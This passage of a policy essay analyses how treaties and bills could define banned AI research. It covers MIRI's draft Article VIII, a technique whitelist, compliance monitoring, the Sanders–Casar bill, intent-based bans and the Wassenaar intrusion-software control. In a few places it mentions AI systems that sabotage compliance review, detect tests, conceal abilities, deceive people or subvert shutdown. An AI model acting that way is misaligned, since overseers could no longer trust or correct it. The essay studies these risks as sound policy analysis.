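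| Machine-learned weather model | Outside if it uses known methods, otherwise unclear | Permitted |

The book draft clearly covers Polar Express, the improved orthogonalization routine, because the definition names optimizers and the clause sets no minimum improvement. It also covers Google's tiling rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It does not cover the matrix-multiplication scheme that uses 48 multiplications unless someone uses it to train a model faster.

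The ban on research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning" makes it unclear whether research on linear programming is allowed. Both drafts define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring, among other things, cognition, planning or learning. An airline scheduling program that uses linear programming does planning without machine learning, so a judge could treat a new algorithm for it as research into another kind of AI. The drafters surely did not have such programs in mind. Their November notes give examples such as brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and "GOFAI", the older style of AI built on hand-written symbols and rules.

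Under the book draft, a mathematician's legal position also depends on which methods AI companies use. Improving the orthogonalization routine would have been unrestricted in 2014 but restricted once developers adopted Muon, even though the mathematics had not changed. She can learn about Muon's adoption from the published literature, but companies keep many other methods secret, so she cannot know whether her theorem improves one of them.

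The November draft removes most of these problems and probably permits all five test items. Polar Express and the tiling rule are real AI capabilities research, but the draft would probably permit them because neither reduces computation dramatically.

### "Dramatically", "significantly" and "general"

Scher and colleagues do not say how large a saving has to be to count as dramatic. The transformer, with its roughly sevenfold saving, presumably qualifies. Muon is harder to classify. Moonshot AI's figures imply a saving of about 1.9-fold and those of Wen and colleagues only 1.1-fold, and nobody could have known either number before running the experiments. If officials required a twofold saving, Muon would narrowly miss it on Moonshot AI's figures and fall far short on those of Wen and colleagues.

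A series of small improvements raises a more serious problem. Suppose that the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms comes from ten equal improvements. Each one then multiplies efficiency by

3^(1/10) ≈ 1.116

which means that it saves about 10 percent of the computation. An official who judged each paper separately could reasonably find none of them dramatic and approve all ten, and the computation needed for a given ability would still fall to a third within the year. Scher and colleagues give this steady decline as their first reason for restricting research at all, so the November wording may permit much of what it is there to stop. The book draft has no such gap. A drafter could close it by capping the total gain per year, but then the sixth paper might be illegal only because five others came out before it.

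In their notes on the clause, Scher and colleagues say the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better algorithms for running finished models. That is wider than the clause itself and at least as wide as the book draft. If governments adopted the notes as official commentary, a researcher could rely on the word "dramatically" in the treaty and then find that the commentary has no such limit.

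"Significantly" refers to progress toward superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so a reviewer would have to judge whether a result is a significant step toward a point that nobody can locate. The drafters avoid this difficulty for training runs by presuming that anyone who breaks the compute limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, but they provide no similar presumption for research.

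Who benefits from the exception for applications depends on the meaning of "general", but the treaty does not define "general-purpose AI systems". It still defines the "methods used to create frontier models", a phrase that Article VIII no longer contains. Medical diagnosis is a reasonably specific application, but the drafters also list "scientific discovery", which could mean a program that predicts the shapes of proteins or one that reads papers, forms hypotheses and runs experiments in any field, including AI. The second program would probably not be protected, because the exception excludes work that advances general cognitive abilities, but the official would have to rely on that condition alone rather than on the list.

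The drafters also state the condition in two ways. One paragraph leaves application-specific research unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive abilities "toward ASI levels", and the next encourages such research if it does not advance general abilities at all. A drug-discovery project that made language models slightly better at reasoning might meet the first version of the condition but not the second.

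Methods developed for one application can also be used in others. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a system for machine translation, and an official reading their paper could have called translation a specific application. The November clause would not automatically have exempted their work, because it depends on what research leads to, not its subject. But to apply the clause, the official would have needed to foresee that a translation system would become the basis of nearly all language models.

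### Officials who interpret and change the rule

Both drafts leave doubtful cases to a Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement explains that representatives of every signatory would staff the division. The division sorts restricted research into two classes. Governments must monitor "controlled" research and make it available for review. They must prevent "banned" research, and they may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

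Neither draft gives a criterion for deciding which research is controlled and which is banned. This distinction matters more to a numerical analyst than the outer boundary of the clause, since she would have to do some paperwork for controlled work but could go to prison for banned work. Article VIII also has no cut-off date. A lecturer who explained Muon to students ten years after the treaty began could not tell from the text whether she was teaching old knowledge or sharing banned research.

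The division must answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, so the analyst could at least ask before starting. It may also revise the definition of restricted research when conditions change. If a new technique replaced one named in the rule, officials could add the new one without renegotiating the treaty.

In both drafts, the technical body's director-general may change the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. In the book draft, the council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Under that draft, research could be legal in May, banned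 in June and legal again in July because one government refused to extend the ban. Article VIII has no rule for projects that began while they were legal.

The November text also seems to contain a mistake about non-urgent changes. Article VIII refers to a procedure in Article III, but Article III's list of articles under which the technical body may propose changes leaves out Article VIII. The list in the book draft included it.

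Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty requires each country to punish restricted research in proportion to its severity. It also requires a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. This is sensible, since a mathematician might prove a theorem about matrices and then notice that it would speed up AI training. However, the article does not promise her immunity if she reports it.

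International officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in "adjacent areas". They could also place auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research. The book draft would let officials monitor these people's employment and whereabouts, while the November draft mentions only employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Those counts mostly leave out numerical analysts, some of whom would certainly be working in adjacent areas if the division restricted work on optimizers.

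### A list of permitted techniques

Unlike the book draft, the November draft includes an AI Technique Whitelist. A training run above 10²² FLOP may use only the techniques on this list, which the technical body maintains. Inspectors compare the training code with the list before the run begins.

A whitelist shifts the burden of acting to developers, who cannot use a technique the list omits until they persuade officials to add it. Under a ban, a dangerous technique stays legal until officials notice and describe it. A company gains nothing under a whitelist by renaming an old method or inventing one the drafters never imagined, because neither would be on the list. The approval rules changed in the same direction. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a developer who reported a run of this size could go ahead if the agency did not answer within thirty days, although the agency could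 extend the period. In the November draft, the run cannot start if the agency does not answer.

The whitelist also restricts the use of a technique, not knowledge of it. Suppose Polar Express had appeared after the treaty took effect. The whitelist would still have allowed Amsel and colleagues to publish their theorem and test it on GPT-2, and engineers to use it to align scans of machine parts. An AI company would have broken the rule only by using the new coefficients in a run above 10²² FLOP. The inspector at that company would only have had to check whether the routine in the code was on her list, rather than decide whether a theorem about polynomials advances toward superintelligence.

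Scher and colleagues use both the whitelist and Article VIII, which would still apply to the theorem. They keep both because a whitelist does nothing about methods that researchers develop now and use later, in a secret facility or after the treaty has collapsed. Scher acknowledges the same limit in his own similar proposal, which is to review the code of monitored training runs for new methods.

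The drafters do not specify how finely the list divides techniques, though much depends on it. An entry for "optimizers" would permit every future improvement to optimizers. An entry for "Muon" might or might not cover Polar Express. If the entry included the exact coefficients, a company would need a treaty body's permission for routine engineering. The drafters partly anticipate this by letting inspectors approve a set of small modifications before a run starts, but that approval applies only to the single run and does not change the list.

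The whitelist can also block research that Article VIII encourages. A biologist or climate modeller with a new network design could develop it freely but could not use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until officials listed it. For example, Evo 2, a genetic model, used a new design suited to very long sequences. Scher and colleagues do not say whether one of the draft's carve-outs would also lift the whitelist requirement. Scher's later proposal would restrict such researchers less, because inspectors would look only for new methods relevant to frontier AI. But inspectors would then have to decide which methods are relevant, which the whitelist does not require.

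### The drafters' case and the missing details

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly because better algorithms would undo a limit on computation. They expect that much better algorithms exist, because today's models need far more data to learn than a person does.

*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also argues that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, even though no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. The police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. It gives no evidence for the 99.9 percent figure. Scher is more cautious and expects work on frontier AI to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. Even a fall to 10 percent would be a very large reduction, and it is plausible for companies,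 which need investors and cannot easily recruit for illegal work.

The same deterrence would affect people whose work is legal. A statistician who invents a faster way to fit regressions could gain a publication, but she would risk a criminal investigation if an official decided that her method also trains neural networks. She may drop the project even if the clause permits it. Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They hope the damage outside AI will be small, but that depends on both where the boundary lies and how confident researchers like her can be that their work is legal.

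The drafters have acknowledged that the clause is unfinished. Late in 2025, after the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested several tests for banned research, one drafter replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on the question. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since published reports on distributed training, detecting hidden training runs and verifying how chips are used, but none of the titles suggests a definition of restricted research. The team's report *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. It recommends aiming them narrowly at research that increases general capabilities, but leaves their exact scope to others.

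### Reviewing plans, papers and code

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, also leaves the boundary undefined and examines how governments could check compliance wherever the boundary is drawn. He lists 28 mechanisms. Eight address covert projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations and interviews with researchers. Twelve apply to declared organizations and five to monitored chips. The other three are meant to keep methods and capable models from spreading.

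Several of them would require someone to classify individual pieces of research. With pre-registration, researchers in high-risk fields would submit their plans before starting. Hospital ethics boards already review experiments on patients in a similar way, though Scher thinks software could make the process much faster. He thinks the main benefit would be preventing accidental violations. Pre-registration would also make violations harder to excuse, because anyone found doing banned work would either have been approved by mistake or have avoided registering. The difficulty, he says, is that the effects of research are hard to predict, as they were for the orthogonalization routine.

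Pre-publication review takes place after the research has produced a result, so a reviewer can judge more than a plan. But the researchers already know the result, so refusing publication only keeps it from others. Scher notes that computer scientists often work semi-publicly, in shared code repositories, and that those in high-risk fields would have to stop doing so. Each small improvement an analyst makes to open-source software might count as a publication.

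Automated code review would use an AI system to screen an organization's code, experiment logs and research documents and pass on only the findings that bear on compliance, so that inspectors did not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the screening happened every time, and they would have to trust an AI system that people might trick and that might itself try to sabotage the process. Scher gives the example of a finding that some code implements a new training algorithm and is therefore restricted research. Newness is much easier to detect than a material advance toward superintelligence, but testing for newness would flag a new way of training the galaxy-and-star model as readily as a new way of training Kimi K2.

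Scher admits that how well such checks work depends on the definition. If a treaty banned all new training, software could look for the patterns of power and memory use that distinguish training from running a finished model. He expects most realistic definitions to be harder to enforce. Monitoring what people ask AI systems to do raises the same problem, because a classifier would have to determine whether a student who wants better coefficients for Newton–Schulz is aligning scans or building an optimizer.

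One of Scher's mechanisms avoids classifying research. Outside experts would regularly test AI models for gains in ability that the permitted computation does not explain. This could reveal ten small improvements that did not seem dramatic individually. But it works only on models the experts can access, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. Scher treats a surprising score as grounds for an investigation, not proof of a violation.

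### An invented example: reviewing 300,000 papers

Even a good reviewer makes many mistakes when restricted papers are rare. As an invented example, suppose scientists submit 300,000 papers a year in fields close to AI, 2 percent of them are restricted, and a reviewer correctly judges 95 percent of the restricted papers and 95 percent of the rest.

Restricted papers: 300,000 × 0.02 = 6,000

Restricted papers caught: 6,000 × 0.95 = 5,700

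Restricted papers missed: 6,000 − 5,700 = 300

Permitted papers wrongly flagged: 294,000 × 0.05 = 14,700

The reviewer flags 5,700 + 14,700 = 20,400 papers, of which only 5,700, or 28 percent, are restricted. Permitted papers outnumber restricted ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than there are restricted papers.

A right of appeal would correct only some of these errors. Suppose authors appeal a third of the flagged papers, permitted and restricted alike, to a panel that is also right 95 percent of the time. The panel would clear 4,655 permitted papers and mistakenly clear 95 restricted ones. Another 10,045 permitted papers would stay blocked, mostly because their authors never appealed. A student with a minor result, for example, may find it easier to change topic than to appeal.

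An automatic second review of every flagged paper works much better if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. They may not, because papers that mix mathematics with AI, such as Polar Express, are likely to confuse both.

| Procedure | Restricted papers blocked | Restricted papers missed | Permitted papers blocked | Share of blocked papers that are restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 5,700 | 300 | 14,700 | 28% |
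| One review, and a third of flagged authors appeal | 5,605 | 395 | 10,045 | 36% |
| Second review of all flagged papers, with independent mistakes | 5,415 | 585 | 735 | 88% |
| Second review that wrongly confirms half of the false flags | 5,415 | 585 | 7,350 | 42% |
| One review, of machine-learning papers only | 5,130 | 870 | 1,230 | 81% |

The independent second review frees 13,965 permitted papers but also lets through another 285 restricted ones. Most scientists would accept that exchange, but a government that fears another advance like the transformer might not. Appeals also don't recover any of the 300 restricted papers that the first reviewer missed, because no author appeals against permission to publish. To find them, officials would have to review all 279,600 cleared papers again. At the same accuracy, they would find 285 of the 300 and wrongly flag another 13,965 permitted papers.

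The last row covers a case in which 30,000 of the papers are about machine learning, including 5,400 of the 6,000 restricted ones. Reviewing only those 30,000 papers cuts false flags by more than nine-tenths, even if the reviewer is no more accurate. But all 600 restricted papers in other fields escape review, and that number would grow as authors learned to present their work as numerical analysis. Scher would also narrow the scope, by imposing registration and review mainly on high-risk organizations and researchers.

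These figures all depend on every paper having a correct classification. Until the treaty says how large a saving counts as dramatic, two careful reviewers could disagree about Muon without either making a mistake, and an appeal would only replace one official's opinion with another's.

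## Bans defined by result, intent or generality

A legislator who cannot say which research is dangerous can instead ban the result she fears. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in Congress on September 23, 2026, takes this approach. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies support the American bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

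### What the Sanders–Casar bill forbids

The bill combines three rules, each with its own definition. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the ban on superintelligence and the pause on advanced AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article that quotes the bill, describes the ban on "precursor" traits.

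| Rule | What it covers | When an official could tell that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | A system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | After the system exists |
| Ban on precursor traits | A system with any one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | After someone tests the system |
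| Pause on advanced AI | A system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Before training starts |

The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

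The criminal provisions apply to many people besides engineers. Reason reports that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, even for use inside a company. An investor or a hobbyist with a downloaded model could therefore break the law. People are liable whether they act recklessly or on purpose. A person faces up to 20 years in prison, and a company faces what Sanders's office calls the corporate death penalty. The same penalties apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the rules.

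Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Roll Call's report mentions an exemption for research. A mathematician who only publishes proofs would still probably not count as developing anything under the bill, because a theorem is not a system. That distinction would not protect a university group that trains a model and finds that it has a listed trait.

### Counting domains

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in September. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill on September 3 covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's language models arguably fit that wording, since they match people at translation, programming and many exams. According to Stan, the definition in the bill as introduced requires a system to outperform people in most domains.

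"Most" is a stricter word, but applying it requires counting domains. Suppose a regulator divides intellectual work into 20 domains and finds that a model beats people in 12 of them, or 60 percent. By that count, the model is superintelligent and its developer may go to prison. But suppose six of the 12 were different kinds of programming, and a second regulator merges them into one. The model then beats people in 7 of 15 domains, or 47 percent, so it is legal. The regulator also has to choose which people to compare the model with, because a model can beat a typical adult at chemistry and lose to a chemist.

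The other half of the definition doesn't require counting, but it is harder to test. Nobody can safely find out whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try, so officials would have to use the precursor list to infer the answer from lesser abilities.

### Precursors that exist today

The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Reason, is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders's office gave as an example of a banned ability when it announced the bill.

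In a press release about the bill, the sponsors wrote that current models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories are developing now. It cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. People could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but they would have less room to argue over "automate" because no adverb qualifies it.

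This reading is fair, and it may not trouble sponsors who want to stop advanced development anyway. But it makes the ban on traits more important than the pause. The pause ends when the department is ready, while the ban on traits appears to continue, so a company could get its charter and still be barred from running a current frontier model. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a general model that can plan and program drug discovery experiments can probably do the same for machine learning. To preserve the medical use, the department, which is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, would have to remove one use of a skill and leave the others.

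Taken literally, some of the traits also describe modest programs. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs. A spam filter that keeps learning from its user's corrections changes how it works. The software that produced the automated credit scorecard described earlier chose the variables itself, which automated a step in developing a statistical model. A judge could exclude these programs by finding that none of their abilities could lead to superintelligence. But if having a listed trait is enough, as Reason describes the bill, being harmless would not exempt them.

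Casar has since proposed a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, he told a podcast in November that such a bill would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The existing bill uses the term once without defining it, and a definition will be difficult to write. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, found the tiling rule that shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. In that case an AI system improved its own successor, but few people would want to criminalize such a small improvement. A drafter would have to state how large an improvement, or how little human involvement, turns ordinary engineering into prohibited research.

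### The test items under the bill

| Test item | Under the Sanders–Casar bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Free | It has none of the traits and needs almost no computation |
| Matrix-orthogonalization routine | Free | It is a fixed calculation, not an AI system |
| Faster matrix-multiplication algorithm | Free | It is a fixed calculation, though an AI system that discovers one may have a listed trait |
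| New linear-programming algorithm | Free | The same applies |
| Machine-learned weather model | Free | It has none of the traits, and GraphCast used about a thousandth of the computation that triggers the pause |

The bill would spare ordinary mathematics more reliably than the European definition or the book version of the draft treaty would. It would also spare the genetic model Evo 2, whose training used less than a quarter of the computation that triggers the pause.

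The bill would leave people free to publish and use new algorithms, but mathematicians might still lose the AI systems that find them. An unreleased OpenAI model found the new linear-programming algorithm, and AlphaEvolve found the matrix-multiplication scheme with 48 multiplications. Both systems search for better algorithms, and a prosecutor could describe that as a capacity to accelerate AI research.

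For the same reason, the bill barely restricts AI capabilities research done by people. Google's researchers could have invented the transformer during the pause, since the experiments in their paper used about 1/250,000 of the threshold. Jordan and colleagues could have released Muon, and Amsel and colleagues could have improved it. Companies could collect such methods during the pause and use them all when it ended.

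Companies might get under the threshold sooner by switching optimizers. By Moonshot AI's estimate, Muon needs about 52 percent of the compute that AdamW does, so a run that needs 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with AdamW would need about 0.99 × 10²⁵ with Muon, just under the threshold. Whether switching for this reason would be illegal depends on what counts as circumventing the pause. Companies would run identical code whether they adopted Muon to save money or to escape the pause, so a court could distinguish them only by their motives.

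### Acting before the result

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, criticized bans of this type in 2025, a year before the bill. She argued that officials cannot enforce a rule defined by the final outcome until the harm has happened. If the law forbids AI that could destroy humanity, the only conclusive proof of a violation is a catastrophe, after which there may be no court left to enforce the law. She concluded that a ban has to name precursor capabilities and set thresholds for them, so that officials can intervene while the system is still harmless.

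One answer is that people can sometimes be prosecuted before the result occurs. The police can arrest people who plan a bombing before they have a bomb, because attempt and conspiracy are crimes in themselves. This helps against a company that announces it is building superintelligence, but not against one that trains a larger model without knowing what the model will be able to do, because American courts generally require intent for an attempt. Recklessness is easier to prove, but a reckless developer has usually committed no crime until the forbidden system exists. An outcome rule therefore still applies too late to the developers who worry Hernandez most.

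A ban defined by outcome could also state a goal and leave the details to a regulator, as much of safety law does. A legislature forbids unsafe aircraft, for example, and engineers at an agency decide how strong a wing must be. Those engineers can test a wing until it breaks, but a regulator of superintelligence would have to set limits without ever having seen the failure, so it would still face Hernandez's problem.

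The Sanders–Casar bill largely follows her advice. It names precursors, sets a computation threshold, and requires pre-development plans, which give the department a chance to object before training starts. However, only the computation threshold is a number. "Greatly accelerate" has no figure, and the published accounts give none for how much help with weapons is too much. Testers can also look for the traits only in a model that at least partly exists, and developing that model is itself the offence. A developer could stay within the law by testing often during training and stopping early, if the law protected developers who did so.

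Defining a trait by a number would make the rule clearer, though still less exact than it appears. Suppose the law forbids any model that can complete half of all AI research tasks of a certain kind, and testers use 100 of those tasks. A model whose true success rate is 47 percent is legal, but it has about a 31 percent chance of completing 50 or more. With 1,000 tasks, its chance of reaching half falls to about 3 percent, but someone has to write 1,000 realistic research tasks and keep them secret from developers. A model slightly above the limit will also sometimes score below it, and a company that may choose among several tests will report the lowest score. An official issuing permits can deal with these errors by setting the limit cautiously and testing again, but a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the true rate was at least half.

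### Judging what people are trying to do

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested in 2024 that a ban could target intent. It would be illegal to write general AI, conspire to write it or hire people to write it. He pointed out that criminal courts already judge mental states. Whether a killing is murder or an accident can depend entirely on what the killer meant to do, and juries infer that from letters, purchases and the testimony of friends.

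The main advantage of this rule is that it protects nearly everyone outside AI. The hospital statistician wants to predict which patients will return, the meteorologist wants to forecast rain, and Kovářík in 1970 wanted to find the nearest orthogonal matrix. None of the five test items would be illegal unless its inventor had an unusual purpose. A statistician would need to know only her own purpose, whereas the book version of the draft treaty would require her to know which methods AI companies use.

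A computer scientist and legal scholar replied to Benson-Tilsen that intent would be hard to prove and that developers would have plausible deniability. Evidence of intent would be easy to find at present, since OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company will try to build artificial general intelligence. But soon after a ban based on intent passed, OpenAI could truthfully describe its work as improving a programming assistant. A better programming assistant needs the same things as a general AI, including longer memory, sounder reasoning and the ability to correct its own mistakes.

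Companies cannot hide their purposes as easily as individuals can, however. A large project has to recruit people, persuade investors and choose between competing goals, and all of this leaves records. It also depends on many people keeping quiet. Suppose each employee who knows the real aim has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n employees does so is

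1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5 percent for a team of five and 87 percent for a company of 200. The figure of 1 percent is invented, and loyal employees with valuable shares may be much less likely to talk. But the calculation shows why a ban on intent would be more effective against a frontier laboratory than against a few friends with rented chips.

A ban on building general AI could deter people even if it were imperfect. Only some people who break insider trading laws are convicted, but the laws still keep most banks from openly trading on secrets. Such a ban would probably discourage investors and prevent companies from advertising for staff, even if prosecutors lost many cases. Ambitious students might choose another field. But for someone who believes that a single successful project could kill everyone, a law that stops nine projects in ten is much less reassuring than an insider trading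 law that is equally effective. The argument for deterrence is strongest if building general AI requires a large organization, and it weakens each year that better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

A ban's reach also depends on which mental state the law requires. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American state laws, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. If prosecutors had to prove that researchers' purpose was to create general AI, Polar Express would be legal, because Amsel and colleagues wanted a faster and more accurate routine for Muon. If knowing that the work would help others build general AI were enough, they might be guilty, since they knew who uses Muon. If recklessness were enough, anyone who published an improvement to a common matrix routine would be at risk, because they could foresee that an AI company might adopt it. Sanders and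 Casar apply recklessness to people who develop or possess dangerous systems, where the standard is demanding but workable. In a ban on research, it would remove most of the protection that an intent requirement gives mathematicians.

Even the strictest intent-based ban has a gap, because people can use results that others published for different purposes. A numerical analyst with no interest in AI can publish a better way to compute the polar factor, and an engineer trying to build general AI can copy it the same day. Only the engineer would be committing a crime, and rightly so, but the engineer's laboratory would keep benefiting from the analyst's work.

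The word "write" is also a problem, because engineers write the training program, which may be quite short, and the computer finds the weights. The ban would therefore have to cover training as well. It would also need some definition of general AI, since a jury cannot decide whether a defendant was trying to build it without knowing what it is. The jury could rely on the defendant's own description if he called his system general AI, but a careful defendant would avoid the term.

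### Six tests for generality

Benson-Tilsen returned to the problem in 2025 with six tentative tests that try to identify general AI research from the work itself.

The simplest test is to make researchers declare a narrow task. A meteorologist can do this easily, as can an astronomer who fits a logistic regression to tell galaxies from stars. The inventor of a linear-programming algorithm can state her task precisely in one line of algebra, but that line covers airline schedules, animal feed and electricity grids. If officials accept it as narrow, they will find it hard to reject a language-model developer who declares the task of predicting the next token. If they require a practical use instead, the developer fails, but so do the three algorithms among the test items, because their inventors cannot list all the uses.

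Another test forbids searching over rich spaces of algorithms. This comes close to describing what is special about deep learning. Different weights make a large network carry out different procedures, and gradient descent searches among those procedures for one that works. The test allows logistic regression, because its weights can only move and tilt a single flat boundary. It also allows the three algorithms, because each is one fixed procedure. It forbids the weather model, even though training searches only among procedures for forecasting weather.

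The test would also catch some ordinary software. Engineers who write compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, sometimes have a computer search millions of short instruction sequences for the fastest one. The test also treats a discovery differently from the method that produced it. AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication scheme by searching over programs, but the scheme is a fixed list of arithmetic steps. A drafter would have to decide how many weights make a space rich, which would turn the test into a limit on scale.

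Benson-Tilsen's third suggestion is to require that a project depend on knowledge of its domain. An inspector could check by asking what would remain of the project if the researchers knew nothing about the subject. The star classifier passes because it relies on an astronomer's judgment of which measurements matter. The weather model is less clear, because its designers choose the variables and arrange them on a globe but leave the network to learn the physics. The more a scientific field relies on learning from data, the worse its projects do on this test. For the three algorithms, the result depends on whether mathematics counts as a domain. For example, the linear-programming algorithm required deep knowledge of many-sided solids but no knowledge of airlines.

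The transfer test would classify a method as general, and ban it, if it still works when someone copies it into a different domain. This would cover the systems that sponsors of a ban fear, which perform well at law, chemistry and programming without changes, but it would also badly damage research. Logistic regression classifies galaxies, patients and borrowers equally well. The orthogonalization routine that aligns scans of machine parts also serves quantum chemists, and matrix-multiplication algorithms normally work on data from any field. Mathematicians value a numerical method largely because it works on problems its inventor never saw, so the test would ban most of the good methods.

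A drafter could repair this test by applying it only to trained systems. It would then separate narrow systems from general ones fairly well. The weights that separate galaxies from stars are useless for credit scoring, and a trained weather model cannot read a contract, while a trained language model can do many unrelated jobs. The ban would cover none of the five test items, since the three algorithms have no trained weights. But Muon and Polar Express have no trained weights either, so the repaired test would no longer restrict research.

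Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harmful things, has the same strength and weakness. The testers would work from a list of abilities, much like the list of precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill. None of the five items would cause a problem, since testers could not get a logistic regression, for example, to design a weapon. However, the method finds abilities only after someone has trained a system, and testers cannot use it to assess a new algorithm. They can also miss an ability that a model conceals or that appears only with better instructions.

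Under the last test, researchers must give domain-specific reasons for thinking their approach is promising. The astronomer can explain that a galaxy looks blurred and a star looks like a point. The meteorologist can explain that tomorrow's weather in a place depends mostly on today's weather nearby. A developer whose only reason is that larger networks do better at everything would fail. The test can be applied before any experiment, so it is useful to an agency that reviews grant applications. It would be less useful in court, because scientists are practised at finding respectable reasons for work they already want to do. A laboratory could, for example, present a general learning method as a project on protein shapes.

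The table shows how the test items do if officials read each test as Benson-Tilsen's wording suggests, without the repair to the transfer test.

| Test | Logistic regression, for galaxies | The three algorithms | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares a narrow task | Passes | Depends on whether a mathematical task counts | Passes |
| Avoids rich spaces of algorithms | Passes | Pass | Fails |
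| Depends on domain knowledge | Passes | Depends on whether mathematics is a domain | Unclear |
| Does not transfer | Fails | Fail | The trained model passes, but its design may not |
| Lacks the listed abilities | Passes | Pass | Passes |
| Has domain-specific reasons for promise | Passes | Depends on whether mathematics is a domain | Passes |

A law that required a project to pass every test would ban most of applied mathematics. A more sensible law might restrict only work that fails at least four of the six tests. It would allow logistic regression and the weather model but restrict training a frontier language model. If mathematics counts as a domain, each of the three algorithms fails only the transfer test and would be allowed. Otherwise, each also fails the tests on the task, domain knowledge and reasons, and would be restricted.

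A legislature that wanted to protect numerical analysts would therefore have to recognize mathematics as a domain. AI developers would then ask for the same treatment. Training neural networks is also a specialized subject, and Jordan and colleagues could have given good reasons, specific to that subject, for expecting Muon to work. To keep such work inside the ban, the legislature would have to say that machine learning is not a domain. It would then have to define machine learning and decide whether the term includes logistic regression.

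## The export control on intrusion software

Governments have already put a function-based definition of software into force, while Benson-Tilsen's tests are only suggestions. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. The members wanted to keep commercial spyware away from repressive governments, but their wording also covered much of the work of protecting computers from intruders. The United States did not finish its version of the control until 2022.

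*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the idea of the control to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Human-rights groups pressed for action, and Britain and France negotiated the new entries. In *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), Wolf, then the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for American export rules, names three companies whose products the members had in mind: Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France.

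Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a control list by consensus. The arrangement cannot bind them, so each government writes the list into its own law. A company then needs a licence from its government to export a listed item.

### What the definition covered

A program had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as those that confine a program to a closed-off part of the computer. Second, it had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside. In short:

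(avoids detection OR defeats protection) AND (takes or changes data OR runs outside instructions)

The drafters excluded some products by type, including debuggers (which programmers use to find errors), copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices. The exclusions did not depend on whether the computer's owner had agreed to the intrusion.

The control also did not apply to intrusion software itself. It covered the items around it.

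| Item | Controlled under the 2013 text? |
|---|---|
| Intrusion software | No |
| Systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it | Yes |
| Technology for developing those systems | Yes |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | Yes |
| Published software and information | No |

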